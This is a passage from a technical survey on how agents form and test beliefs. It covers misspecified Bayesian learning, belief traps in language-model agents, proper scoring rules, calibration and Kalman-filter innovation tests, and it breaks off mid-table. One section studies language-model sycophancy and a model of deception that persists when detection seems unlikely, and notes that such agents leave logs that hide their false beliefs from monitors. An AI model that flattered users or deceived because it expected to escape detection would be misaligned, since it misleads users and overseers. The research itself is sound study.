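The second condition describes where Bayesian learning leads. After t rounds, the data have multiplied the odds of model 1 against model 2 by roughly e to the power t(K₂ − K₁), so a model that fits worse than the best one eventually loses all its probability. An action the agent never takes has zero weight in K, so the data don't limit the agent's beliefs about that action beyond what its set of models already imposes. Esponda and Pouzo prove that an equilibrium always exists, and that if the agent's behaviour settles down, it settles on an equilibrium.

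For example, suppose a room has two doors, A and B, and the robot can try one each day. It earns 10 if the door is open and nothing otherwise. The robot assumes that a caretaker unlocks exactly one door each morning, A with probability θ and B with probability 1 − θ. In fact, the caretaker unlocks A on 60% of days and B on 90%, independently of each other, so no value of θ is right.

A robot that always tries A finds it open on 60% of days. Setting θ to 0.6 matches this rate exactly and implies that B is open on only 40% of days, so the robot stays with A and earns 6 a day instead of the 9 it would earn from B. The misfit K is zero, so comparing the robot's predictions with its observations would reveal no fault, no matter how long the record is. The robot could find evidence of the error only by trying B. Always trying B is also an equilibrium, with θ at 0.1.

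Occasional exploration may not be enough to correct the robot's preference for A. If it has tried A on a fraction π of days, the best-fitting θ is 0.6π + 0.1(1 − π), which is above 0.5 when π is above 0.8. A robot that tries B one day in ten therefore estimates θ as 0.55 and still prefers A. Its model now predicts that B is open 45% of the time, although B was open on 90% of the days the robot tried it. The robot keeps using this model despite the mismatch because it has no better one.

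Esponda and Pouzo give a human example of the same kind, based on a story by Tversky and Kahneman. An instructor sees a student perform, praises or criticises the student, and then sees a second performance. The two performances are independent, so the feedback has no effect. Students tend to do better after a poor performance and worse after a good one, but the instructor overlooks this regression to the mean and concludes that criticism works and praise does harm. The instructor then begins to criticise slightly above-average performances as well, and praises only the best ones, which are followed by the largest declines. Suppose criticising a good performance lowers the instructor's payoff by twice the amount by which the performance exceeds the average. The instructor then settles into criticising 81% of performances, whereas an instructor with correct beliefs would criticise 50%. Unlike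 the robot that only tries A, this instructor could learn from existing records that feedback does nothing, by using a model that lets the second performance depend less strongly on the first.

Some agents never settle on one action. In another example, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10, and every demand curve it considers is too flat. Selling at 2 leads it to believe that 10 would earn more, and selling at 10 leads it to believe that 2 would. In the only equilibrium, it charges 10 one time in 36. When it does, it expects to sell about 6.7 units but sells 2 on average.

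### Sycophancy as an equilibrium

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply this theory to language models. Their main case is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. The agent can either agree with a mistaken user or correct the user. Agreement earns approval with probability p_S, and correction with probability p_H. The agent assumes that these two probabilities sum to 1, just as the robot assumes that exactly one door is open. If a share π of its past replies were agreements, its best-fitting estimate of the approval rate for agreement is

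θ* = π p_S + (1 − π)(1 − p_H)

and it agrees whenever θ* is above 0.5. The outcome depends on which approval rates exceed one half.

| True approval rates | Agent that assumes the rates sum to 1 | Agent that knows both rates |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement above 0.5, correction below | Agrees | Agrees |
| Correction above 0.5, agreement below | Corrects | Corrects |
| Both above 0.5 | Settles on either, depending on its history | Chooses whichever earns more approval |
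| Both below 0.5 | Switches back and forth | Chooses whichever earns more approval |

Rewarding correction more than agreement is enough to make an agent with a correct model honest. The misspecified agent is sure to become honest only if agreement also fails to win approval more than half the time. With approval rates of 0.6 for agreement and 0.9 for correction, the same numbers as in the two-door example, a sycophantic agent changes its behavior only once corrections make up more than a fifth of its history.

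Xu and colleagues apply the same mathematics to hallucination, replacing agreement with fluent falsehood. They model deception separately, as a choice between a safe honest action and a deceptive one that has a high reward unless the agent is caught. The agent can only consider detection probabilities within a fixed interval. If the whole interval lies below the break-even probability, at which both actions have the same expected reward, the agent will keep deceiving however often it is caught. If the interval spans the break-even probability, an honest agent never learns how risky deception is because it never tests its belief about the risk.

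They tested the sycophancy model on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Users made false statements, for instance that the Earth is flat, and each language model had to answer "agree" or "correct". It was instructed to maximise a satisfaction score and shown its last ten replies with their scores. Across a grid of approval rates, the language models behaved much as predicted in the table. They almost never agreed when only correction was rewarded, varied widely from run to run when both answers were rewarded, and switched answers most often when neither was.

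This does not show that language models assume the two rates sum to 1. An agent could have no model of its environment and simply repeat a reply after approval and change it after disapproval. It would also switch most when both rates are low, and mostly correct users when only correction brings approval. Xu and colleagues argue that their results rule out standard equilibrium models, but the standard agent in their comparison already knows both rates, while the language models had to learn them from ten observations. A more direct test would show a language model the scores for agreement alone and ask it to predict the score for correction.

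The deception experiment is even weaker evidence for the theory. The "overconfident" agents chose the deceptive action almost every time, even when detection was certain, but their prompt told them to put the risk below 10% and added that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". The agents may simply have followed instructions, and the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary training ever produces such a fixed belief. The theory is better supported as a warning to people who monitor agents. An agent that always agrees leaves no record of how users react to corrections, so monitors can't tell from its logs that its belief is false.

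### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

In the cases so far, the agent's observations are genuine, but it draws wrong conclusions from them or fails to observe something relevant. An agent can also mistake its own past actions for evidence about the hidden state. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes how this happens in sequence models, which learn to predict the next item in a record. Such a model can be turned into an agent by having it carry out the actions it predicts.

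Suppose a sequence model learns from the logs of an expert robot that watches the door through a ceiling camera, but the logs omit the camera's images. The expert heads for the door 90% of the time when it is open and 10% of the time when it is closed. In these logs, heading for the door is good evidence that it is open, multiplying the odds by nine.

Now the model controls a robot that has no ceiling camera. It starts at even odds, so it predicts that the expert would head for the door with probability 0.5. It chooses at random with that probability and happens to head for the door. The model treats this action in its history like one of the expert's, so its belief in "open" jumps from 0.5 to 0.9, even though the action was random and carried no information about the door. If the robot then looks and reads "closed", the model's belief falls only to 0.69. The robot will probably keep heading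 for the door, and if the expert's choices at successive steps are independent given the door's position, doing so raises the belief again, to 0.95. Each such action shifts the belief more than a reading from the 80% sensor, which changes the odds only by a factor of four.

The remedy is to treat the agent's actions as interventions. In the theory of causality, an intervention sets a variable from outside and so cuts its link to its usual causes. For a door that doesn't move, the two ways of updating are

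- action as evidence: b′(s) ∝ O(o | s, a) × P(a | s) × b(s)
- action as intervention: b′(s) ∝ O(o | s, a) × b(s)

where P(a | s) is the probability that the expert would take action a in state s, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The second version drops this factor because the robot chose without seeing the door, so its own probability of choosing the action was the same whether the door was open or closed. Heading for the door then leaves the belief at 0.5, and the "closed" reading lowers it to 0.2. The robot can still learn from the effects of its actions, such as a collision.

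The delusion requires a hidden confounder, something the model cannot see that influenced both the expert's actions and the observations. In the example, this is the door's position, which the expert could see. If the expert had relied only on readings that appear in the logs, its action would have been equally likely in either state given those readings, and the extra factor would cancel out. *Shaking the foundations* acknowledges that such delusions may not matter much in many practical domains.

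Treating actions as interventions also requires a causal model, and a network that has only learned to predict the next item does not distinguish the expert's choices from the workings of the environment. The paper proposes training the network differently on actions and observations. The learner takes its own actions while a teacher supplies what the expert would have done at each point, and it trains on the observations that actually occurred.

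### Belief traps in language-model agents

An agent that is free to explore and faces no confounder may still get stuck because it updates badly. Zou and colleagues (2025) study this in language models that ask questions to find a fixed hidden answer. They measure an agent's distance from the truth by its log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the true state. The expected progress from one question is the reduction in log loss that an ideal update would achieve, minus the agent's update error. This error is the expected gap between the agent's own update and the ideal one.

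Their central assumption is that this error grows with distance from the truth. Above some threshold, an agent whose log loss is Ψ has an update error of at least

mΨ − c₀

where m is positive and c₀ is not negative. The ideal gain, by contrast, has a ceiling. A reading from the 80% sensor reduces the log loss by at most 0.83 nats on average, however wrong the belief is. If m is 0.1 and c₀ is zero, the error is at least as large as any possible gain once the log loss reaches 8.3 nats, when the agent gives the truth a probability of about one in 4,000. From there, the expected log loss stops falling. If m is 0.5, this happens at 1.7 nats, a probability of 0.19. Zou and colleagues call such a set of beliefs a belief trap region.

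The paper's own proof compares the agent with an oracle and gives a much looser threshold. For this sensor and a slope of 0.1, the trap would begin only above 100 nats. The paper also defines the trap as a region that the agent never leaves, but the proof shows only that log loss does not fall on average while the agent is inside, so lucky answers could still get it out. Tests on tasks with a known state suggest that language models often recover from wrong beliefs. Another result limits how soon an agent must fall into the trap, but with the same numbers it applies only if even the oracle's log loss stays above 100 nats, which no ordinary puzzle would produce.

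The assumption is also stronger than it looks, because the update error keeps growing only if answers push the agent further from the truth, and by a larger amount the more wrong it already is. An agent that ignored every answer would be permanently stuck, but however far it was from the truth, its update error would equal the ideal gain, which is at most 0.83 nats in the example.

Zou and colleagues tested the assumption on one task, in which the agent infers a user's taste in films and states its estimate as a list of numbers. They used the squared distance between the estimate and the true preferences instead of log loss, and replaced the ideal update with a standard formula for linear problems with Gaussian noise. From more than 150,000 updates by Qwen2.5 models, they took the errors above a threshold chosen by inspection, found the 10th percentile within each band of distance, and fitted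 a line to those percentiles. The slope was about 0.10 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.47 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

Both slopes are positive, as the assumption requires, but the test can't distinguish between an agent that ignores answers and one whose estimates move away from the truth because of them. Under squared distance, the formula can gain more when the estimate is further off, so an agent that never changed its estimate could also show a growing error. For the smaller model, the fitted line stays below zero until the squared distance reaches 31, so it doesn't show that the model did worse than the formula at shorter distances. The slopes are also inconsistent with the paper's suggestion that weaker models have steeper slopes.

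### Stopping when progress stalls

The paper's practical proposal, T³, depends less on the theory. It applies to reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that led to reward. If an agent asks three good questions, then ten useless ones, and fails, training may discourage the good questions along with the rest. T³ therefore cuts a training run short once the agent appears to be stuck. The agent's belief is not directly observable, so T³ tracks the set of answers still compatible with the feedback and stops the run when this set has shrunk by no more than a chosen amount for k steps in a row. The details differ by task.

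| Task | Sign of no progress | Steps before stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Guess a hidden number | A guess that earlier feedback had already ruled out | 1 |
| Explain a puzzling story by asking yes-or-no questions | The judge answers "unknown" | 5 |
| Identify hidden logic circuits | No candidate eliminated | 3 |
| Estimate film preferences, or recommend a film | The stated estimate moves away from the true preferences | 2 |

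A larger k reduces false stops but delays detection. Zou and colleagues derive a bound for a signal with independent Gaussian noise at each step. Waiting six steps keeps the chance of a false stop on any one stretch of six useful steps below 5%, provided that useful steps exceed the stopping threshold by at least one standard deviation of the noise after allowing for bias.

They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters using three reinforcement-learning algorithms, with and without T³. With T³, 17 of the 18 scores rose and one fell by 0.1 points. The abstract reports gains of up to 30 points, but the largest gain in the results is 41 points, from 14.67 to 55.67 on film recommendation. The abstract also says T³ cut the use of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, by up to 34%. On the circuit task, training with T³ reached a given reward with 66.4% of the tokens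 needed without it.

Some of the benefit comes from shorter runs. On the circuit task, one of the algorithms scored 61.67 without T³ and 77.83 with it. Stopping at random, with a 10% chance at each step, scored 69.00, which is nearly half the gain without any detection. Raising the chance to 50% lowered the score to 13.17. Choosing the right moment to stop did matter on the film-preference task, where random stopping that cut about as many runs as T³ scored 44.67 at best, compared with 49.00 for T³ and 42.00 for ordinary training.

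The film tasks also show that the rule is hard to carry over from training to deployment, because detecting a lack of progress in these tasks requires knowing the true preferences. Zou and colleagues tried a version that stops when the agent's stated estimate has barely changed over several steps, and it scored between 44.33 and 50.67 depending on the threshold. But an agent that has found the right answer also stops changing its estimate, so a monitor using this rule on a deployed agent would raise an alarm whether the agent is stuck or has found the right answer.

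### Poor questions and poor updates

An agent may stop making progress because it asks questions that reveal nothing or because it fails to use the answers. Zou and colleagues (2026) distinguish these two problems and argue that each can keep the other in place during training, which they call information self-locking. A good question earns no extra reward if the agent ignores the answer, so training does not reinforce asking it. But if the agent asks only poor questions, it gets no practice in using good answers.

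Their theorem covers agents that are weak at both skills. In each training update, an agent's question quality can improve at most in proportion to its skill at tracking beliefs, and its belief tracking can improve at most in proportion to a weighted sum of both skills. When both are close to zero, neither can grow quickly. The theorem gives a minimum number of updates before the agent escapes, so it implies a long delay but not necessarily a permanent trap.

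Rising rewards can hide the problem. In the simulated medical interviews, Zou and colleagues replaced every answer from the patient with "unknown" and measured how much the agent's score fell. It fell from 41.25 to 30.50 before reinforcement learning and from 61.00 to 55.50 afterwards. Training made the agent more accurate but roughly halved the loss from removing the patient's answers. A measure of how consistently the agent kept to its initial judgement rose from 78.7 to 92.8. Zou and colleagues interpret this as stubbornness, although an agent whose first judgement is right more often also has less reason to revise it.

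Zou and colleagues' remedy, AREW, adds a rough label to each step during training. A question gets a positive label if the reply contains new evidence and a negative one otherwise. An update gets a positive label if the agent's stated confidence in the correct answer rises and a negative one if it falls. The method then shifts credit within each run from the negative steps to the positive ones and leaves the final reward unchanged. They tried it on seven tasks and two models, labeling either the questions alone or both the questions and the updates. All 28 scores were higher than with ordinary training, though one rose by only 0.4 points.

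The labels also help show whether a model's questions or its updates are at fault. On one version of the preference task, a Qwen model scored 18.33 with ordinary training, 32.00 with labels on its questions alone, and 80.33 with labels on both its questions and its updates. A Llama model of similar size went from 11.00 to 73.00 with labels on its questions, and to 77.67 with labels on both. The main obstacle seems to have been poor updating for the Qwen model and poor questions for the Llama model, though better questions can also improve updating indirectly.

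The size of these gains is uncertain. When Zou and colleagues reversed labels on the same task, the Qwen model scored 40.0 with 10% reversed but 65.0 with 20% reversed, which suggests large variation between training runs. Labels carry no information when half of them are reversed at random, so the theory predicts no benefit in that case, but the model still scored 30.3, against 18.3 for ordinary training.

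## Choosing a measure of the gap between belief and truth

An engineer can compare an agent's belief with the true state or with the ideal belief, or calculate how much more reward a better belief would have earned. These measures can give conflicting results. Suppose the delivery robot's readings give an ideal belief of 0.7 that the door is open, but the robot's own belief is 0.99. This is a serious error by most measures of distance from the ideal belief, but if the door happens to be open, the robot's belief is closer to the true state than the ideal belief is.

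Every measure assumes that the agent's probabilities add up to 1, but the probabilities a language model gives may not. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) checks this with Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. An agent that gives 0.6 to "open" and 0.5 to "closed" would pay 1.1 in total for a bet on each. Exactly one of the bets will pay out 1, so the agent loses 0.1 either way.

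### Scores that need the true state

The Brier score is a common alternative to log loss. For two states, it is (p − y)², where p is the agent's probability that the door is open, and y is 1 if it is open and 0 if it is closed. Lower values are better for both measures. Both require knowing the true state, which evaluators of language-model agents usually read from a simulator or a task database.

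| | Robot's belief (0.99) | Ideal belief (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss if the door is open | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Log loss if the door is closed | 4.61 | 1.20 |
| Average log loss | 1.39 | 0.61 |
| Brier score if the door is open | 0.0001 | 0.09 |
| Brier score if the door is closed | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Average Brier score | 0.294 | 0.210 |

The averages assume that the door is open 70% of the time, as the ideal belief implies. When it is open, the robot gets the better score even though it had no good reason to be so sure. A closed door wouldn't prove that the belief was unwarranted either, since warranted beliefs are sometimes false. A single episode's outcome therefore can't show whether a belief was warranted.

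In this example, the robot's log loss is 3.40 nats higher than the ideal belief's when the door is closed, and lower by about a tenth of that when it is open. After only ten such episodes, the ideal belief has a 97% chance of a lower total log loss than the robot's belief and an 85% chance of a lower total Brier score.

The ideal belief scores best on average because both scores are strictly proper, which means the correct probabilities have a better expected score than any others. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

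A simpler measure, the probability that the agent gave to the true state, is not proper. The robot gives the true state an average probability of 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70, while the ideal belief gives it 0.58. Zou and colleagues used log loss in their 2025 paper on belief traps but switched to this probability in 2026 as their measure of belief quality. Filbry and colleagues also use it to compare language models with a Bayesian reasoner in simulated experiments. They acknowledge that a model that jumps to a conclusion can score higher than the Bayesian on a single run, but expect the Bayesian to win on average. They are right about a model that stops learning, but a model that updated correctly and then exaggerated its confidence in the leading hypothesis would score higher on average than a Bayesian with the same evidence.

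### Distances from the ideal belief

The KL divergence from the ideal belief to the robot's is

0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.99) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 0.78 nats

Calculating this measure requires the correct model but not the true state, so it can reveal an unwarranted belief in a single episode, before anyone knows whether the door is open.

It also equals the gap between the two average log losses in the table, 1.39 − 0.61. Each strictly proper score has a matching divergence of this kind. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) lists the squared difference for the Brier score, which here is 0.29², or 0.084. If two agents receive the same observations, the difference between their average log losses estimates the difference between their KL divergences from the ideal belief. An engineer with a record of true states but no correct model can therefore tell which agent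 is closer to the ideal, but not how close either one is.

The KL divergence from the ideal belief to the robot's is 0.78 nats, but in the other direction it is 0.31. If the robot ruled out a closed door, the divergence from the ideal belief would be infinite, while the reverse would be only 0.36. Filbry and colleagues measure from the ideal belief because they think it is worse for a scientist to discard a valid hypothesis too early than to keep an invalid one too long. To avoid infinite values, they set a floor of one in a million and raise any probability below it to that value. The results depend on this floor. If an agent ruled out a state with an ideal probability of 0.7, the divergence would be 9.1 nats with their floor and 4.2 nats with a floor of one in a thousand, so a few such cases can dominate an average.

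KL divergences also do not add up like distances, because they violate the triangle inequality. *Approximate Planning for Factored POMDPs using Belief State Simplification* (2013) has to work around this. The divergence from 0.7 to 0.9 is 0.15 nats and from 0.9 to 0.99 it is 0.14, but from 0.7 to 0.99 it is 0.78. An engineer who has shown that two approximations are each accurate therefore cannot add their errors to bound the total.

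Total variation behaves like a distance. For the robot it is 0.29 + 0.29 = 0.58. (Many authors halve it so that it ranges from 0 to 1.) The error in the agent's expected reward for an action is at most half the total variation times the range of possible rewards. Suppose the robot gains 1 by driving through an open door and loses 19 in a crash, a range of 20. The limit is then 0.29 × 20 = 5.8. The robot's error reaches this limit, since it values driving at 0.99 − 0.19 = 0.8 and the true expected value is 0.7 − 5.7 = −5.

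*Sparsity Is Necessary* (2026), a theoretical analysis of language-model agents, uses worst-case total variation as its only measure of the model's quality. This is convenient for proofs, but errors about rare states barely change total variation. If the ideal belief gives a closed door a probability of 0.001 and the agent gives it zero, the total variation is 0.002, while the KL divergence is infinite. As Waghmare and Ziegel note, total variation also does not match any proper score, so the shortcut of comparing two agents by their average scores does not work.

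### When some states are closer than others

Suppose the robot is looking for the recipient of its parcel, who is in one of two rooms. The ideal belief assigns probability 0.7 to the first room, but the robot assigns it 0.99. The KL divergence is 0.78 nats and the total variation is 0.58, whether the rooms are 2 metres apart or 50. The Wasserstein distance also depends on how far the misplaced probability has to move. Here 0.29 of the probability is in the wrong room, so the distance is 0.58 metres for the nearby rooms and 14.5 metres for the distant ones.

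The Wasserstein distance is useful for positions, temperatures and other quantities because it accounts for how far apart the states are. If all states are equally far apart, as with a door that is either open or closed, it is just a multiple of total variation. When the true value is known, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) also accounts for distance, unlike log loss. For a belief that puts all its probability on one value, the CRPS is the absolute error. If the recipient is 10 metres down the corridor, a robot that is certain the distance is 11 metres scores 1 and a robot that is certain it is 40 metres scores 30, but both have an infinite log loss.

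The distance has to reflect what matters for the task. A robot 80 cm wide can pass through a doorway of 81 cm but not one of 79 cm, although the two states are only 2 cm apart. Demirci and colleagues show that two beliefs close in Wasserstein distance have similar best achievable costs, but their conditions require costs to change gradually with the state, and at this doorway they change abruptly. The timing of the measurement also matters. In Kara and Yüksel's striped-prior example, the priors converge but the beliefs after a reading do not, so the belief to measure is the one the agent acts on.

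In *The Wasserstein Believer*, Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues (2023) trained a network to update an agent's belief, with access to the true state during training. They proved that the error in expected reward stays small if the Wasserstein error is small and the model of the environment is accurate. In training, however, they minimised the KL divergence, because it is easier to optimise than Wasserstein distance. They measured it from the agent's belief to the exact one, the opposite direction to Filbry and colleagues, because this requires samples only from the agent's belief. Their guarantee carries over to KL divergence only when that divergence approaches zero.

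### Calibration over many episodes

An agent is calibrated if events happen as often as its probabilities imply. When it gives a probability of 0.99 that a door is open, the door should be open 99% of the time. Checking this requires the true states from many episodes but no model of the environment. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups the episodes by stated probability, finds the gap between the average stated probability and the actual frequency in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

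Suppose the ideal belief in "open" is 0.7 on half of all days and 0.3 on the other half.

| Robot | Belief in "open" | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.7 or 0.3 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.210 | 0.70 |
| Overconfident | 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.294 | 0.70 |
| Uninformative | Always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.50 |

Resolution measures how well the agent's probabilities separate days on which the door is likely to be open from days on which it is not. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen open door received a higher probability than a randomly chosen closed one, with ties counting as half. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, warn that a constant prediction can be perfectly calibrated and useless, like the third robot's. The Brier score catches both kinds of fault because it equals

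squared calibration gap − resolution + uncertainty

where the uncertainty, 0.25 here, depends only on how often the door is open. The overconfident robot has the worst Brier score but is the easier one to repair. An engineer can replace 0.99 with 0.7 and 0.01 with 0.3 and recover the ideal belief, whereas no such relabelling can restore the information that the third robot discarded.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that training with a proper score reduced a language-model agent's expected calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 on simulated household tasks, without loss of performance. At each step, the agent stated its confidence that the task would succeed, but an agent can be right about the hidden state and still fail. The agent mainly learned to recognise tasks that it would fail, and was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same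 task.

Estimates of calibration error depend on how the engineer groups the predictions. Suppose the uninformative robot starts reporting 0.501 at open doors and 0.499 at closed ones. Its calibration error jumps from 0 to about 0.5 if the groups divide at 0.5, but stays near 0 if both values fall into the same group. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that such choices can change which of several methods scores best.

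When an agent acts over many steps, calibration at each step doesn't guarantee a calibrated forecast for the whole task. Lin and colleagues show this with a coin toss, and an equivalent case is a caretaker who is equally likely to open both of two doors or neither. A robot that gives each door a 0.5 chance of being open is calibrated, but if it multiplies the two, it gets a 0.25 chance of getting through both, when the true chance is 0.5. If the caretaker always opened exactly one door, the true chance would be zero.

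Pooling the steps can also hide errors. An agent might always be 70% confident but succeed 80% of the time when judged at an early step and 60% at a late one. If both steps supply equally many cases, the agent looks calibrated overall. Lin and colleagues therefore measure calibration separately at several checkpoints. They tested four models over runs of up to 50 steps and found late overconfidence that pooling had hidden. The agents' stated confidence also did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

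### The reward that a wrong belief costs

Decision loss is the expected reward that an agent gives up by acting on its own belief instead of the ideal one. For a single decision it is

maxₐ ρ(b, a) − ρ(b, â)

where b is the ideal belief, ρ(b, a) is the average reward of action a under that belief, and â is the action that looks best to the agent. With a gain of 1 for passing and a loss of 19 for a crash, driving breaks even when the door is open with probability 0.95. The robot's 0.99 is above this, so it drives, at an expected value of −5. The ideal belief of 0.7 would have kept it where it was, at a value of 0. The decision loss is 5.

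Poupart and Boutilier (2013), in *Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs*, argue that anyone who simplifies a POMDP agent's belief should judge the result by this loss and not by KL divergence. They extend the definition to plans of several steps. Each plan has an expected value in each state, and the agent chooses the plan with the highest average value under its approximate belief. Their method bounds the loss in advance by finding every plan that an approximation could make the agent switch to. It requires a solved POMDP, and computing the bounds increases the solution time quadratically in the worst case.

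Like Even-Dar and colleagues, they warn that a very small error in the belief can cause a large loss. Suppose the robot loses 9,999 in a crash instead of 19, so that driving breaks even at 0.9999. If the ideal belief is 0.999 and the robot's is 0.99999, the KL divergence is only 0.004 nats, but the robot drives and loses 9 on average.

The stakes can therefore affect which of two beliefs is worse. For example, when the ideal belief is 0.7, the robot's belief of 0.99 could be worse than a belief of 0.4 at some stakes and better at others.

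| Robot's belief | KL divergence | Squared difference | Decision loss if a crash costs 19 | Decision loss if a crash costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.084 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.4 |

The KL divergence and the squared difference also rank the two robots differently, because they weight decision losses differently when summing them over all possible stakes. Let c be the break-even probability, with losses scaled to c for a crash and 1 − c for failing to use an open door. The robot that believes 0.99 makes a mistake only if c is between 0.7 and 0.99, and then loses c − 0.7 on average. Adding up these losses with a constant weight of 2 gives 0.084, the squared difference. A weight of 1 ÷ (c(1 − c)) gives 0.78, the KL divergence. This weight is 4 at even stakes and about 101 at c = 0.99, so the KL divergence emphasises decisions in which one kind of mistake is far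 worse than the other. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) attributes the general theorem to Schervish's work of 1989.

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, derive practical advice from this. For independent decisions, they recommend a form of decision loss when the stakes are known, and the Brier score or log loss when they are unknown. If the stakes are known to lie within a range, they average the losses over only that range. Their survey of 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024 found that most researchers used none of these methods. At two of the conferences, more than half used accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no answers. Accuracy treats 0.7 and 0.99 alike because both count as "open", so it would not detect the robot's overconfidence.

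Calculating decision loss as defined here requires the ideal belief. With a long enough record of true states, an engineer can instead calculate the agent's swap regret, which is how much it would have gained by always replacing one of its actions with another. If the door was open on 70% of the days the robot drove, staying put on those days would have gained it 5 a day. Hu and Wu's *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) uses the largest swap regret over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. This is zero only for a calibrated agent, but it is also zero for the robot that always says 0.5.

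*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that nobody can reliably estimate this measure from a finite record. If a calibrated agent never states the same probability twice, each probability has only one outcome, and there is always a better action in hindsight. The apparent regret therefore stays above a fixed level however many episodes there are. One remedy is for the agent to round its probabilities before acting on them. With ordinary grouping, the error is then inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of episodes, so halving it takes eight times as many. Bairaktari and colleagues propose a smoother grouping that needs fewer episodes.

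### A large divergence that changes no action

Now suppose the robot's belief is 0.01 while the ideal belief is still 0.7. The KL divergence is 2.6 nats, more than three times as large as before. But at a crash cost of 19, staying put is the better choice under both beliefs, so the immediate decision loss is zero.

Poupart and Boutilier give a similar example from a factory. Two parts come from the same machine, and a fault in the machine is likely to spoil both. An agent that treats the two parts as independent has a badly wrong belief about the pair, but loses nothing if it later makes a separate decision about each part. It would lose something if it inspected one part to decide what to do with the other.

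The robot's error can still matter. If it keeps looking, it needs six "open" readings in a row from the 80% sensor to raise its belief above 0.95, whereas the ideal belief would need two. It may also decide that looking again is pointless and never correct its belief. The stakes may change too. If a bumper reduces the penalty for a crash to 1, the robot will still stay put and lose 0.4 on average.

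A proper score is a better guide than the loss on today's decision when the future uses of a belief are uncertain. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) describes such a score as the expected reward from a portfolio of future decisions whose stakes the agent does not yet know. If the episode ends with this one decision and no one uses the belief again, the divergence causes no loss. An engineer who wants only to prevent losses can then ignore it, but one who wants to fix how the agent updates its beliefs should not, because the same fault may produce a belief of 0.99 the next day.

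The measures below all require the true state or the correct model. Without either, an engineer has to test the belief against incoming observations.

| Situation | Measure | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling out the truth would be disastrous | Log loss | True states | A single zero makes the average infinite |
| A few extreme errors should not dominate the average | Brier score | True states | Hardly distinguishes a wrong 0.99 from a wrong 0.9999 |
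| Finding faults in the update, even in one episode | KL divergence from the ideal belief | Correct model | Depends on the direction, and on the floor for tiny probabilities |
| Limiting the error in expected reward when only the range of rewards is known | Total variation | Correct model | Barely registers rare states |
| The state is a position or another quantity | Wasserstein distance, or CRPS if the true state is known | Correct model, or true states | The distance may not reflect the task |
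| Checking whether stated probabilities can be taken at face value | Calibration error | True states from many episodes | Misses beliefs that are calibrated but uninformative |
| One decision with known stakes | Decision loss | Correct model and payoffs | Ignores errors that matter only later |
| Many decisions with stakes in a known range | Brier score or log loss restricted to that range | True states and the range | Ignores errors that matter only outside the range |

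## Testing a belief against incoming observations

An agent's belief about the hidden state implies a forecast of its next observation. An engineer can check that forecast after the agent is deployed, even though nobody can see the true state. Suppose the delivery robot is almost certain that the door is open. Its sensor is right 80% of the time, so the robot should expect about two "closed" readings in every ten. If it gets eight or more, either its belief or its assumed model is wrong, or it has seen a chance result with a probability of about 1 in 13,000.

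The general procedure repeats three steps:

1. Use the belief and the assumed model to predict the next observation, along with how far off the prediction is likely to be.
2. Record the innovation, which is the difference between the actual observation and the predicted one.
3. Test whether recent innovations average zero, are as large as the model says, and are independent of each other.

If the agent's model is correct and it updates by Bayes' rule, its past innovations don't help predict the sign of the next one. A pattern that did would be information about the hidden state that the belief should already have used. If a test finds such a pattern, the fault could lie in the belief, the transition model or the sensor.

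### Innovations in a Kalman filter

Engineers developed many of these tests for the Kalman filter, which computes the exact Bayesian belief when the state is continuous, all relationships are linear and all noise is Gaussian. The belief is then Gaussian, so the filter only has to store a mean and a variance (or a covariance matrix, if there are several quantities). In the prediction step, the filter shifts the mean according to the agent's action, increases the variance to allow for errors in the movement, and predicts the next reading. The innovation ν is the actual reading minus the predicted one, and its predicted variance S combines the uncertainty about the state with the sensor's noise. In the correction step, the filter moves the mean by a fraction K of the innovation. This fraction, the Kalman gain, is close to 1 if the sensor is much more reliable than the prediction and close to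 0 if it is much less reliable.

Suppose the robot is driving towards the door and measuring the distance to it. Each move adds an error with a standard deviation of 15 cm, and the range sensor's error has a standard deviation of 10 cm. After a few steps, the variance of the belief before each reading settles at 300 cm². S is then 300 + 100 = 400 cm², so a typical innovation is about 20 cm, and K is 300 ÷ 400 = 0.75. If the robot predicts 500 cm and reads 540 cm, its new estimate is 530 cm.

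The normalised innovation squared, or NIS, compares the innovation with its predicted size:

NIS = ν² ÷ S

With several measurements, ν is a vector, S is a matrix, and the formula becomes νᵀS⁻¹ν. If the filter's assumptions hold, the NIS follows a chi-square distribution with m degrees of freedom, where m is the number of quantities measured, so its mean is m and its variance is 2m. For a single measurement, the NIS exceeds 3.84 in 5% of cases and 6.63 in 1%. The 40 cm innovation has an NIS of 4, which is unusual but not alarming.

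Suppose ten successive innovations are 35, 2, 41, −12, 24, 38, 7, −5, 30 and 20 cm. Their mean is 18 cm.

| Test | Value | Limits with a 1% false-alarm rate | Result |
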